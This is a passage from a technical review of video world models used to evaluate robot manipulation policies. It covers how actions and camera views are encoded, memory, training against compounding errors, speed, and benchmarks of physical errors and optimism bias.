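### Actions as tokens

In most of these systems, the action is an extra input to a network that learned from ordinary video. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *dWorldEval* that this design is why world models ignore commands, because what the generator learned about how videos usually continue overrides a weak action signal. Their model converts images, the instruction and the robot's actions to discrete tokens and puts them in one sequence, so that every image token can draw directly on the action tokens.

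Training uses a discrete version of diffusion, which hides some of the tokens that describe the future image instead of adding noise. The model learns to fill in the hidden tokens. At test time, all of the future tokens start hidden, and the model fills them in over 16 rounds. It also predicts a token for progress on the task.

To check that the model uses the actions, Li, Zhou and colleagues gave it actions from other episodes, and its predictions got worse, as expected if it uses them. They attribute the model's responsiveness to actions partly to training it from scratch on robot data, but they state in their appendix that it started from an existing 8-billion-parameter model. Their comparisons with video generators do not isolate the effect of the tokens, because the starting model and its size also differ.

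Each token encodes a movement in a particular robot's action format, so the world model needs new training data for a new robot body. *dWorldEval* ran several policies in the same world model, which is harder to do with Policy2Vec.

| Action input | Example | New robot body | New policy on the same robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers | WorldGym | Needs a shared action format and new data | Works if its actions fit that format |
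| Policy's latent actions | WorldEval | Needs latent actions from policies for that robot | May need further training |
| Drawn grippers | GE-Sim 2.0 | Can keep the drawing style, but omits the arm | Works once the program calculates gripper poses |
| Drawn skeletons | OSCAR | Needs a new description of the joints | Works once the program calculates joint positions |
| Action tokens | dWorldEval | Needs data with the new robot's actions | Works if its actions fit the same format |

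Even the drawn inputs may not work well on a new robot without new data, because a skeleton shows how an unfamiliar gripper moves but not how well its rubber pads hold a wet cup.

### Why the model needs several cameras

Many policies take images from one or two fixed cameras and another on the wrist. A world model that generates only a fixed view cannot supply all the images such a policy needs. The wrist view can also show contact that the fixed views miss. From the side, the gripper's fingers may hide the block, and the model then has to predict whether they touch without that information. Guo and colleagues report that single-view models can show an object snapping into the gripper without contact.

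The simplest way to generate several camera views is to combine them in one image. The Gemini Robotics Team tiles the overhead, side, left-wrist and right-wrist images and fine-tunes Veo 2 to generate the tiled frames. When the team tests a digitally edited scene, it starts with only the overhead image, and a separately fine-tuned Veo 2 generates the other three views.

Ctrl-World instead puts the patches from its three cameras in one sequence and generates all three views together. Each view can use information from the others, such as the position of a towel that has just left the wrist camera's view. GE-Sim 2.0 saves computation by sharing information between views in only some of its layers.

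Generating the camera views together improves Ctrl-World's images in both the fixed and wrist views. Compared with a version that generates only a fixed view, the full model's image scores correspond to about 40% less squared error in that view. In the wrist view, removing joint prediction roughly doubles the error. But when Guo and colleagues trained a multi-camera version of IRASim, its fixed-view images were slightly worse than those of the single-camera version.

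None of these methods forces the views to agree. The model doesn't draw them from a single 3D scene, so the block can appear in the gripper in one image and on the table in another. *RoboWorld* finds that most physical inconsistencies appear in the wrist view, where the image changes quickly and contact takes up much of the frame.

### Generating one block at a time

A video generator normally makes a short clip of fixed length in one go. Closed-loop evaluation instead needs a new block of frames after each action chunk, so developers use the latest frames as context for the next block.

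Quevedo and colleagues note that generating one frame at a time accumulates errors quickly over hundreds of steps, while generating a long block of frames from scratch is slow. WorldGym lets the user match the block length to the number of actions that the policy outputs at once. Ctrl-World always generates 15 frames, or about one second. If a policy supplies fewer than 15 actions, the program adds dummy actions and discards the corresponding frames. dWorldEval generates only the image at the end of each chunk of two to eight actions. This reduces computation, but a cup that wobbles and settles within a chunk will appear not to have moved.

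In ordinary video diffusion, every frame in a clip has the same amount of noise, so the model never learns to continue from clean frames. WorldGym and RoboWorld use Diffusion Forcing, which gives each frame its own noise level during training. The network learns to handle any mixture of noise levels, including clean past frames followed by a noisy future one, and not to rely on past frames being perfect.

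*RoboWorld* also stops each frame from using information from later frames. The original generator lets frames use later ones, so adding a new frame changes the calculations for all the old ones. RoboWorld can instead store its calculations for past frames and reuse them. With four denoising steps each, RoboWorld generates 15.3 frames a second and Ctrl-World generates 5.7.

### Remembering what the camera no longer shows

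Suppose the wrist camera looks at a mug, turns towards a shelf and then turns back. If the model uses only recent frames and the mug is no longer in them, it has to invent the mug again, perhaps in another colour. According to *Mem-World* (2026), manipulation models need memory mainly because wrist cameras move fast and the robot often blocks the view.

Keeping every frame would make the input too long, so most systems keep a few. Ctrl-World uses seven past frames, one to two seconds apart, and labels each with the arm's position. If the arm returns to an earlier position, the model can find the frame recorded there. In one example, the model drew heavily on the opening frame when it generated the image at four seconds, because the arm was in a similar position in both.

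*dWorldEval* keeps four small images from a fixed camera, with their frame numbers. This uses few tokens and records the general layout, but not details that only a wrist camera captures. *Mem-World* indexes its memories by the surfaces they show, and updates these surfaces as objects move. The model can then look up past views of a mug even if the arm returns from a different direction.

In Ctrl-World's ten-second tests, removing memory raised squared error by only about 12% in the fixed view and 8% in the wrist view, far less than removing the frame-by-frame actions did. Memory probably matters more in longer tasks, where more objects leave the view and return.

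Memory can also preserve mistakes, because everything in it after the opening frame comes from the model. If the block wrongly sticks to the gripper in one segment of video, the model generates later segments using a record of the robot holding it.

### Training on real frames, running on generated ones

During standard training, the past frames come from real recordings, but in a rollout the model generates them, with small errors such as a blurred edge or a gripper a few pixels out of place. The model was not trained on frames with these errors, so its next prediction is slightly worse, and that prediction becomes part of the next input.

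One remedy is to damage the training frames. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) adds a little noise to them. GE-Sim 2.0 imitates the model's errors more closely by degrading parts of the past images and changing the appearance of all camera views together. These methods need little extra compute, but they help only as far as the artificial damage resembles the model's own mistakes.

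The model could instead be trained on its own rollouts. Self Forcing, a method from general video generation, does this, but it causes a problem when the video has to follow actions. For example, a recording might show the gripper closing on a red block and lifting it, while in the model's own rollout the gripper has drifted two centimetres to the side. Training then supplies the recorded command to close the gripper and requires the model to reproduce the recorded next frame, with the block held, so the model learns that closing the gripper beside a block picks it up.

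Step Forcing, the training method that *RoboWorld* introduces, lets the model practise on slightly imperfect frames that still match the recorded actions.

1. The training program takes a real clip and adds a different amount of noise to each frame. It uses the same four noise levels that the model will use in a rollout.
2. The model removes one step of noise from all the frames at once. The results contain some of its own errors but stay close to the real scene.
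3. For a random selection, the program skips this step and keeps the noisy real frame. These are anchor frames, and in a small test they made up half of the total.
4. The model predicts the clean frames from this mixture and the recorded actions, and the program compares them with the real ones.

The method needs only two passes through the network for each training step. In a small test on videos of a robot pushing objects, a step took 0.12 seconds, compared with 0.09 for Diffusion Forcing and 2.4 for Self Forcing, which has to generate whole rollouts in order.

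That test also measured predictions beyond the length of the training clips. Squared error was 0.078 with Step Forcing, 0.111 with Diffusion Forcing and 0.125 with Self Forcing. Step Forcing's error rose to 0.159 without the model's own partly cleaned frames and to 0.414 without anchor frames. The larger increase without anchor frames supports the argument that training on generated frames can break the link between actions and results. Removing anchor frames also did more harm than removing the model's own frames when the test used real wrist-camera video.

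Step Forcing still prepares the model only for errors that arise in a single denoising step from a real frame. After 20 seconds of a rollout, the block may have vanished or changed shape, and the model has not practised recovering from that. *RoboWorld* names keeping objects consistent during sustained contact as a remaining limitation. (The conference abstract for this work, *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, calls the evaluator WorldArena, which is also the name of a separate public benchmark.)

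### Speed and length

A fast model produces more rollouts for the same money, and a person can steer it in real time. Developers report speed in different ways and for images that differ in size and number.

| System | Generated images | Reported speed | Rollout length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | Three views, 192×320 each | 1.6 frames/s | Over 20 seconds |
| dWorldEval | Up to three views, 256×256 each | 1.5 seconds per frame | 30–90 seconds of computing time |
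| GE-Sim 2.0 | Three views | 25 frames in 2.3 seconds | 50 seconds |
| RoboWorld | Three views in one 368×640 picture | 15.3 frames/s | 30 seconds |
| Interactive World Simulator | One view, 128×128 | 15 frames/s | Over 10 minutes |

Wu and Gao measured the Ctrl-World speed when they timed several models on one GH200 processor. OSCAR ran at 2.2 frames per second and IRASim at 2.3, while a 14-billion-parameter model that uses dense 3D points took about 11 seconds per frame.

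Much of the recent gain in speed comes from using fewer denoising steps. *GE-Sim 2.0* trains a fast copy of its model to produce the same range of videos in four steps or fewer. It also trains the model on frames with varying gaps between them, so the model can cover up to four times as much robot time with the same number of frames. The paper gives both 25 and 100 frames for the same 2.3 seconds; the larger figure apparently includes skipped frames. The fast copy was trained with clean, real frames in its memory, but during a rollout it has to rely on generated ones.

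*Token-World* (2026) predicts the tokens that a vision-language model would compute from an image, rather than the pixels. It turns the tokens into a picture only for people to look at. At 0.36 seconds per step, it is twice as fast as IRASim, about five times as fast as Ctrl-World, and about six times as fast as WorldGym.

Frames per second doesn't account for the policy's computing time. *RoboWorld* completed 4,186 rollouts of 30 seconds each in 100 hours on H100 processors, including the time taken by the policies. That is about 86 seconds of processor time per rollout, nearly three times the length of the simulated attempt. At that rate, the 720 rollouts needed to compare a policy with a 60% success rate to one with a 70% success rate take about 17 processor hours, compared with 36 hours of supervised robot time. A developer can also spread the rollouts over many machines.

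The smallest model here, from Wang and colleagues, produced the longest rollouts. It ran for more than ten minutes at 15 frames a second on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. It uses consistency models, which need few steps because they learn to jump from a very noisy image to a much cleaner one. The program also drops old frames once the context reaches a fixed length, so a long rollout takes no more computation per frame than a short one.

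Much of this speed comes from the model's narrower scope. Each frame has one-fourteenth as many pixels as a RoboWorld frame. Wang and colleagues also train a separate model for each task, such as sweeping a pile or grasping a mug, on about 600 recordings that take one person six hours to collect. They restrict some movements too, so the grippers can only move in a plane when pushing a T-shaped block. A laboratory that wants to compare checkpoints on one task may find six hours of data collection and about 18 hours of training on one processor acceptable. But the model cannot test the same policy on a new task or in a different kitchen without more data.

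## Errors in contact, object motion and long rollouts

A video model does not explicitly track objects, so a mug can disappear between frames or move when nothing pushes it. Some of these errors are harmless, but others change what the policy does next or make a failed attempt look like a success.

### Common physical errors

*RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) sorts these errors into five types. Two annotators checked 761 videos of robot tasks from five video generators. For each type, the table gives the lowest and highest share of a single generator's videos that contained the error.

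| Error | What the video shows | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | An object moves before anything touches it | 19.7% | 80.5% |
| Persistence | An object appears, vanishes or duplicates | 12.6% | 56.2% |
| Solidity | An object passes through a solid surface | 10.5% | 53.1% |
| Object deformation | A rigid object changes shape | 23.7% | 57.6% |
| Robot deformation | A rigid part of the arm bends or stretches | 55.6% | 91.7% |

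*WorldPhy* (2026) describes typical errors. A gripper closes beside a cup, but the cup moves with it. An apple merges with another as a robot hand releases it into a bowl, then slides sideways although nothing has hit it. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) also reports objects that keep moving to their goal after the gripper has moved away.

The rates in the table do not apply to policy evaluators, because these generators received only a written prompt and a first frame. Without robot actions as input, they also had to generate the arm's movement. In 95 of the videos, a different robot arm or a human hand did the task.

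Models that follow robot actions make the same kinds of mistake, though. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* includes a rollout in which a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. The rest of the picture looks real, but the policy chooses its next action based on that picture, so it may steer around the new object or try to pick it up.

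Errors can also count against a policy. In one long task in *Mem-World*, Ctrl-World distorted a fork so badly that the policy could not finish grasping it.

Contact is hard to predict partly because small differences have large effects. A three-millimetre error in a gripper's position does not grow while the gripper moves through empty space, but it can determine whether the fingers hold a block when they close. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists these abrupt changes in outcome, along with objects that the camera cannot see, as reasons why long rollouts are brittle.

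### Why image scores miss these errors

A barely visible change in lighting can produce a larger mean squared pixel error than the wrong outcome. Suppose a frame has 192×320 pixels, the size of each view in Ctrl-World, and a block covers 16×16 of them. If the model draws the block in the gripper when it should be on the table, it gets two patches wrong, or 512 of 61,440 pixels. If the squared error in those patches averages 0.1, with pixel values between 0 and 1, they add about 0.0008 to the average for the whole frame. Making the entire frame brighter by 3% of the full range adds 0.0009.

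The same averaging affects training. A standard loss gives every part of the image equal weight, so rendering the tablecloth slightly better can reduce the loss more than getting the grasp right. *DeltaWorld* (2026) and *CAER* (2026) both give equal weighting as the reason models underfit the few places where the robot touches something.

General video-quality scores have a different weakness, which is that they favor properties a physically impossible video can have. For example, a block that glides behind an empty gripper can move smoothly. Yang and colleagues measured how often a motion-smoothness score rated a randomly chosen faulty video below a faultless one. The average across the five error types was 50.3%, no better than guessing.

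Many errors are also brief. In an example from *RoboGaze* (2026), a hand passes through a cup for 0.7 seconds, and a learned judge that scores the whole clip still gives it four out of five for physical consistency. In the long clips of the RoboGaze benchmark, sampling 16 evenly spaced frames skips 68% of the errors that annotators marked.

### Comparing generated attempts with real ones

A generated video can obey every physical law and still mispredict a particular attempt, for example by showing the gripper picking up a piece of fruit that the real gripper missed. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for such errors by pairing each generated video with a recording of a real robot performing the same actions.

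Their main test set has 100 episodes on the AgiBot G2, a two-armed robot that people controlled remotely. The four tasks cover different kinds of motion: picking fruit (rigid objects), hanging towels (cloth), pouring coloured water (liquid) and pulling drawers (jointed objects). Each episode lasts about two minutes and contains a series of attempts. Every attempt ends in a visible result, such as a lifted fruit, an empty grasp or water on the table, and about 40% fail. Other episodes show a second robot, YAM, or human hands.

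The test uses open-loop replay of each whole episode. Duan and colleagues score the generated video from 0 to 100 in four ways.

- Physical state correctness covers the outcome of each attempt. GPT-5.5 looks at the real final frame and writes simple statements about it, such as "The banana is on the table." It then checks whether each statement is true of the generated frame.
- Interaction spatial alignment measures how far the arm and the objects are from their real positions. Software matches visual features between the two videos, and the score falls as the distance grows from 30 to 150 pixels or the matches become less reliable.
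- Key interaction area fidelity compares appearance, but only inside the outlines of the arm and the objects, so the background cannot hide an error.
- Multi-view action coherence repeats the alignment test for the arm in all three camera views.

In a test of the scores, 119 people compared 128 pairs of generated videos with the real recording. Their choices agreed with the four scores 88.1% to 93.2% of the time. Blurring only the background left the fidelity score at 100 in two examples, while blurring the arm and objects cut it to 43.7 in one and 27.5 in the other.

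Another check shows that the outcome score is somewhat lenient. Duan and colleagues replaced each of 40 final frames with the final frame of the previous attempt, so the new frame contradicted the statement being tested. Physical correctness fell by 67.9% on average, more than any other score. But a perfect judge would have given these frames zero, so GPT-5.5 apparently accepted about a third of the wrong outcomes.

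The outcome score also gives partial credit. If three fruits are on the table and the model wrongly shows the robot lifting one, the statements about the other two are still true, and the attempt scores 67. A score of 60 therefore does not mean the model predicted 60% of the outcomes correctly.

### Following the arm without predicting the outcome

Duan and colleagues adapted five models to the AgiBot G2 using 1,779 one-minute recordings of the same four tasks. About 20% of the recorded attempts failed or went poorly. Three of the models were discussed earlier. The other two are Cosmos 3, a 16-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, and DreamDojo, which was trained partly on videos of people. Each table cell shows the score for the first 30 seconds, then for the full episode. The overall score is the average of physical correctness, spatial alignment and fidelity.

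| Model | Physical correctness | Spatial alignment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.54 → 60.26 | 81.40 → 73.49 | 73.86 → 63.33 |
| IRASim | 55.64 → 42.06 | 53.96 → 37.60 | 49.20 → 35.04 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.15 → 38.31 | 57.08 → 29.44 | 49.59 → 30.40 |
| DreamDojo | 53.32 → 37.97 | 53.96 → 18.10 | 50.56 → 27.08 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.12 → 33.43 | 67.41 → 25.26 | 53.99 → 26.60 |

GE-Sim 2.0 is clearly the best of the five. Over full episodes, it scored 73.49 on spatial alignment and 96.96 on keeping the arm in place across cameras, but only 60.26 on physical correctness, so it can follow the arm closely and still get the result wrong.

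The scores measure different things, so the gap between 73 and 60 is weak evidence by itself. Comparing the two parts of spatial alignment is fairer. In the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the objects, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. Every model placed the arm more accurately than the objects, on both robots and with human hands. The arm's path follows almost directly from the actions, whereas the model must infer the objects' motion from contact.

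In one drawer episode, the alignment score was 80.8 but the outcome score was zero, because the model left open a drawer that the robot had closed in the real episode. In a towel episode, the model correctly showed the gripper holding the yellow towel, but the arm and towel took a different path than in the real episode, and the alignment score was only 9.7.

GE-Sim 2.0 did worst on picking fruit. It did better on pouring water than expected given the physics involved, perhaps because a cup is a large target.

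### Decline over two minutes

All five models got worse as the episodes went on. GE-Sim 2.0's overall score fell from 86.1 over the first ten seconds to 63.4 over 120 seconds. Cosmos 3 came second for the first minute, but IRASim had overtaken it by the 70-second mark, so a short test would have ranked those two in the wrong order for long tasks.

These figures are averages from the start of the episode, so they understate the decline. If the frames and attempts are spread evenly, Cosmos 3's fall from 53.99 to 26.60 implies an average of about 17 after the first 30 seconds. The same calculation gives about 60 for GE-Sim 2.0.

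*Ropedia W0* (2026) measured error at individual moments instead, using recordings from a dataset the models had not trained on. The squared pixel error of the 16-billion-parameter Cosmos 3 was 19 times its one-second level after about 14 seconds, and 28 times that level after 31 seconds. DreamDojo's error rose about eightfold by 14 seconds and then barely changed, probably because once a predicted picture has little in common with the real scene, further mistakes hardly raise the average error.

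Most of the tasks developers test policies on are shorter than this. The Veo rollouts last eight seconds, and the Gemini Robotics Team says consistent generation beyond a minute is an unsolved problem.

### Actions chosen by a policy

People steer a robot more smoothly than most policies do. Duan and colleagues therefore recorded another 60 episodes in which a VLA called π0.5 controlled the AgiBot G2. Its actions included hesitation, jitter and corrections, which an evaluator has to handle. These episodes averaged 23 seconds and did not include the drawer task.

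IRASim had the highest physical correctness, at 62.18 against 57.03 for GE-Sim 2.0, even though GE-Sim 2.0 was far ahead on spatial alignment (78.70 against 51.62). The 95% confidence intervals are about seven points either way, so IRASim's lead may be chance. Ctrl-World scored just 27.22. Its score on the first 30 seconds of the human-controlled episodes had been 51.15, which suggests that a model's accuracy on human demonstrations may not hold for a policy's actions. (This was still replay, so π0.5 never reacted to a generated frame.)

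GE-Sim 2.0 receives the gripper's position as a drawing aligned with the image. Duan and colleagues suggest that this helps it follow the arm, which may explain its strong overall results. They call this a hypothesis, since the models also differ in architecture, memory and earlier training. GE-Sim 2.0 had already trained on the AgiBot G1, a similar robot. On YAM, its lead over the next-best model in the first 30 seconds shrank from 19.9 points to 6.8.

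Over full YAM episodes, Cosmos 3 scored much higher than GE-Sim 2.0 on physical correctness (62.85 against 49.37), but its fidelity score was only 16.04. A model that renders objects this badly seems unlikely to predict contact well, so some of its physical correctness points probably came from objects that the robot never moved.

### Adding physical cues to training

One response is to give the model information that cameras lack. *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026) adds readings from touch sensors in a robot's fingertips. The model kept track of objects hidden by the hand, and objects at rest stayed still. However, it needs recordings from robots with these sensors.

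*RoboScape* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead extracts physical cues from ordinary video. Existing software estimates the depth of every pixel and tracks points as they move. The world model learns to predict depth as well as colour, and uses what it learns about depth to help generate the image. It also learns to keep each tracked point looking the same from frame to frame, which makes objects less likely to melt or vanish. Errors in the predicted image count three times as much at those points as elsewhere.

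The table compares versions of RoboScape with and without these additions. The image score is PSNR, which rises as squared pixel error falls. The last column measures how strongly the video depends on the robot's actions, and higher is better.

| Version | Image score | Depth error | Response to actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both additions | 21.85 | 0.360 | 3.34 |
| Point tracking only | 21.95 | 0.392 | 3.49 |
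| Depth only | 21.71 | 0.342 | 2.95 |
| Neither | 21.49 | 0.357 | 1.99 |

The clearest improvement is in the response to actions, and most of it comes from point tracking. The full model has no lower depth error than the version with neither addition. None of these columns measures grasp success.

RoboScape's way of choosing points may also neglect objects that stay still. It keeps the points that move the most, because they tend to lie on the robot and the objects it is handling. In a missed grasp the block doesn't move, so most of the chosen points would be on the arm. The block would get little extra weight just when it matters most that the model predicts it will stay on the table. *DeltaWorld* finds the important regions by removing the arm and the object from the image and checking where the model's internal representation changes, which should include an object that the robot fails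 to move.

Shang and colleagues also tested RoboScape as a policy evaluator. They trained one policy to lift an object, saved a checkpoint every 250 epochs (passes through the training data), and ran each checkpoint 100 times in the world model and 100 times in a physics simulator. People judged the generated videos. Success rates in the world model and the simulator had a Pearson correlation of 0.953, far higher than for IRASim or another video model, iVideoGPT. But the comparison was with a simulator, so it does not show that RoboScape's results match those of a real robot. The test also covered only one task and successive checkpoints of one policy, from early in training until it had stopped improving. Checkpoints that far apart in skill are easier to rank than two finished policies.

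## Predicted success for actions that fail

Optimism bias is a world model's tendency to show success when the given actions would fail in reality. These errors all raise the policy's score, so they do not cancel out over many rollouts.

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a world model would predict success for actions that fail. They altered the actions from successful attempts to pick up and place a cup, then ran them on a real robot arm to confirm that they failed. They gave the same altered actions to Ctrl-World, which they had adapted to the scene using only successful recordings. In 65 of 71 failures, the generated images were closer to those of the successful attempt than to those of the failed one. This measure overstates the problem. In a group of 15 failures that people also rated, it counted 13 of the generated videos as successes, while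 the raters counted eight, or about half.

### Why the scene can outweigh the action

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, partly because the people who collect them often discard failed attempts. If nearly every clip that starts with a block beside a bowl ends with the block in the bowl, a model can predict the ending from the first frame alone.

Xu and colleagues prove a simple version of this. Suppose each starting scene x appears in the data with only one sequence of actions, a = π(x). For any predictor f(x, a) that uses the actions, there is another, h(x) = f(x, π(x)), that ignores them and fits the data equally well, so training on this data gives no reason to prefer f. If the data also contains a failed attempt from the same scene, a predictor that ignores the actions can do no better on the two attempts than assign each outcome a probability of 50%. The proof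 shows only which predictors fit the data, and a trained model may still work out the effect of an action from other, similar scenes.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, describe the suspected result as a product of two parts:

p(video | scene, actions) ∝ p_prior(video | scene) · p_residual(video | scene, actions)

The prior covers what usually happens in such a scene, and the residual covers what the actions change. Suppose a missed grasp has only two possible endings, and the prior gives success 0.95 and failure 0.05, while the residual favours failure by 0.8 to 0.2. Multiplying them gives 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 for success and 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 for failure, so the model shows success 0.19/0.23 = 83% of the time. Failure would become the more likely ending only if the residual favoured it by more than 19 to 1. With a prior of 50% for success, the same 0.8 to 0.2 residual would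 lower the share of successes to 20%.

This is a hypothesis, and Yang, Shen and colleagues do not measure the two parts separately. Written instructions can also bias video models towards predicting success. *RoboTrustBench* (2026) gave video models instructions that conflicted with the opening scene, and the models often showed the robot carrying them out anyway.

### Optimism, insensitivity and pessimism

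*MiraBench* defines the optimism bias of a world model W as

OB(W) = E[ Y(v̂⁻, g) | Y(v*⁻, g) = 0 ]

Here v̂⁻ is the video that the model generates for an altered action sequence, v*⁻ is what really happens, and Y is 1 if a video shows the goal g achieved and 0 otherwise. The average covers only action sequences that fail in reality. If a tester alters 100 action sequences, 80 fail in reality, and the model's videos show success for 60 of those 80, the model's optimism bias is 60/80 = 0.75.

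A low value could mean that the model predicts failures accurately, or that it predicts failure whatever the robot does. A high value could come from a model that predicts much the same outcome for good and bad actions. To tell these cases apart, the tester also needs the model's predictions for actions that succeed.

Xu and colleagues ran this comparison on Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts future images and a value for how well the task will go. They altered demonstrations from four sets of simulated tasks in the LIBERO benchmark, ran them in the simulator to see which failed, and counted a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success. The table shows how often the released model predicted success.

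| Task set | For actions that failed | For actions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79.1% | 69.5% |
| Spatial | 65.7% | 63.4% |
| Object | 54.5% | 42.6% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% | 0.3% |

The model did not reliably distinguish successes from failures on any of the four task sets. Given a random success and a random failure, it gave the success the higher value between 46% and 52% of the time, which is about chance. Optimism bias alone doesn't reveal this problem, and makes the model look poor on the Goal tasks and excellent on LIBERO-10. It looks excellent on LIBERO-10 because it gave low values to successes and failures alike, possibly because its training targets shrink with the number of steps remaining, so even a sound attempt at a long task gets a low value.

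Insensitivity can also appear in the motion of objects. In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated grasps that were misplaced or mistimed, so that the gripper pushed, tilted or dropped the object. They compared five pretrained world models with a baseline that just repeats the first frame. The best model's error in object position was only 10.4% lower than the frozen frame's, and two models did worse than the frozen frame. Cosmos3 Nano followed the gripper fairly well, with 38% less error than the frozen frame, but had only 3% less error for objects. Errors like these can lead to a false success. If a clumsy first grasp should have knocked a cup over but the cup stays upright, the policy gets an easy second try.

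### How optimism changes a comparison of policies

If a model added ten percentage points to every policy's success rate, the ranking and the gaps would stay the same. Optimism bias doesn't work like that, because only failed attempts can turn into false successes, and weak policies have more of them. Let R be a policy's real success rate, b the share of its failures that the model shows as successes, and c the share of its successes that the model shows as failures. Then

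predicted rate = (1 − c)R + b(1 − R) = b + (1 − b − c)R

With b = 0.4 and c = 0, a policy that succeeds 20% of the time scores 52% and one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 88%, so the gap shrinks from 60 points to 36. Pearson's r and MMRV are still perfect, but policies with similar success rates become harder to tell apart. Policies that succeed 60% and 70% of the time score 76% and 82%, and by the formula for paired tests, distinguishing them takes about 720 starting scenes instead of 360.

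A world model can rank policies in the wrong order if b, the fraction of failures it predicts as successes, differs between them. It probably does differ, because a model seems more likely to turn a near miss into a grasp than to predict that a robot that has stopped halfway will finish the task. If a policy with a true success rate of 60% fails mostly through near misses and has b = 0.5, its predicted success rate is 80%. A policy with a true rate of 70% and b = 0.3 has a predicted rate of 79%, so it ranks below the worse policy.

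*ProWorld* provides a real example of compressed gaps. Before its developers added simulated failures to the training data, the line of best fit across 12 policy–task pairs was predicted = 0.76 × real + 18.4 percentage points. A policy that always fails would score about 18%, and a real gap of 50 points would appear as 38. In terms of the formula, b is about 0.18 and c about 0.06. Pearson's r was 0.93 all the same. (Noise in the measured real rates also flattens a fitted line, so part of the compression may not come from the model.)

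### MiraBench's altered actions

MiraBench, published in May 2026, tests world models at three levels. The first is physics adherence, meaning that objects keep their shape and identity and fall and slide plausibly. The second is action following, meaning that the video shows the task done when the actions or instructions are good. The third is optimism bias, which MiraBench tests by altering actions from successful attempts in six ways. Each task gets three of the six alterations, always including weak grip and early release.

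The table describes each change. It also shows how many attempts failed when Xu and colleagues tested the same six types of change on LIBERO-Goal, with 280 attempts per type at five levels of severity.

| Change | What MiraBench does to the actions | Failures in 280 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grip | Halves the left hand's joint commands from 40% of the way through | 122 |
| Early release | Cuts the left hand's commands to 2% between 40% and 80% | 140 |
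| Carry slip | Moves the left hand's commands forward by a quarter of the attempt | 12 |
| Contact oscillation | Shakes both arms between 25% and 70% | 74 |
| Wrist tilt | Adds 0.8 radians (46°) to the wrist joints between 15% and 85% | 103 |
| Overshoot | Multiplies the left arm's joint commands by 1.3 between 10% and 75% | 33 |

Yang, Shen and colleagues state that each change is guaranteed to cause failure under correct physics, but they didn't run the altered actions to check. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, only 484 of 1,680 attempts (29%) failed, and even at the highest severity only 47% did. If a tester assumed that all 1,680 would fail, a perfect world model would correctly show success in the other 71% and get a bias score of 71%.

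LIBERO has a different robot and different tasks, so MiraBench's true failure rate could be much higher. On the real arm, three of the four types of change that Xu and colleagues tried made every attempt fail, while some attempts with wrist tilt succeeded. But there are reasons to doubt the guarantee in MiraBench too. Four of its changes affect only the left arm or hand, so they would do little to an attempt made with the right. Half of the 12 model configurations take written instructions, so Yang, Shen and colleagues described each change in words. In their description of overshoot, the robot corrects its position and grasps the object, and in their example for wrist tilt, it moves the apple to the crate, so a model that shows success in these cases has followed its instructions.

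### What MiraBench found

MiraBench uses a vision-language model, InternVL3-78B, to judge the videos. For the third level, the judge receives seven frames from late in the attempt, each paired with the matching frame from the video for the unaltered actions. For each pair, it classifies whether the object is in the same place or state in both frames. If most of the seven answers are "same", MiraBench records optimism bias. The score in the last column below is the share of cases without this bias.

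| Model | Size | Object consistency | Task completion | Failures preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot actions as input** | | | | |
| DreamDojo | 2B | 21.3 | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 | 2B | 43.3 | 92.0 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo | 14B | 38.7 | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 | 14B | 53.0 | 92.0 | 12.8 |
| Cosmos-GR1 | 2B | 30.5 | 68.0 | 17.5 |
| Cosmos-GR1 | 14B | 30.3 | 54.0 | 15.4 |
| **Text as input** | | | | |
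| Cosmos-GR1 | 14B | 10.3 | 76.0 | 30.8 |
| Wan 2.1 | 14B | 51.7 | 58.0 | 87.2 |
| Wan 2.2 | 5B | 65.2 | 92.0 | 56.4 |
| Happy Horse | Closed | 92.0 | 96.0 | 56.4 |
| WanX | Closed | 77.2 | 70.0 | 46.2 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Closed | 85.7 | 100.0 | 35.9 |

"GR1" marks models with further training on recordings of the GR-1 humanoid robot. Policy evaluators take robot actions as input, so the first six rows are the most relevant. Each of those models preserved less than half of the supposed failures.

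Yang, Shen and colleagues conclude that how well a model shows successful attempts is a poor guide to how it handles failing ones. The table supports this. Across its 12 rows, the correlation between task completion and failures preserved is 0.06. The correlation between object consistency, the table's closest measure of visual quality, and failures preserved is 0.37, which could easily be chance with so few models.

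They also conclude that larger models are no more reliable, and there is no sign that size helps. All but one of the scores in the last column are multiples of 1/39, so each score probably comes from about 39 cases. If so, only the drop from 48.7 for the small DreamDojo to 12.8 for the large one is too big to be chance, while the drops for DreamDojo-GR1 and Cosmos-GR1 could be chance.

After further training on GR-1 recordings, the small DreamDojo went from completing 14% of tasks to 92%, and its preserved failures fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. This drop seems to support the explanation based on successful data, but the earlier score may have been higher partly because the model rarely showed success under any actions, and so rarely showed false successes.

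The scores are harder to interpret because the judge is not asked whether either video shows success. The large DreamDojo completed only 18% of tasks with good actions, yet MiraBench records optimism bias in 87% of its altered attempts. In most of those, the model is more likely to have shown the same unsuccessful ending in both videos than to have shown success, which would be insensitivity to the actions rather than optimism. Optimism is a more plausible explanation of the same 87% for the GR-1 version, which completed 92% of tasks with good actions.

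The question can also inflate a model's score. If both videos fail in different ways, the judge answers "different" and the model gets credit for preserving a failure. Wan 2.1 has the best score in the table, but Yang, Shen and colleagues describe a case where its video for the original instruction had already failed completely, so it had no success to repeat.

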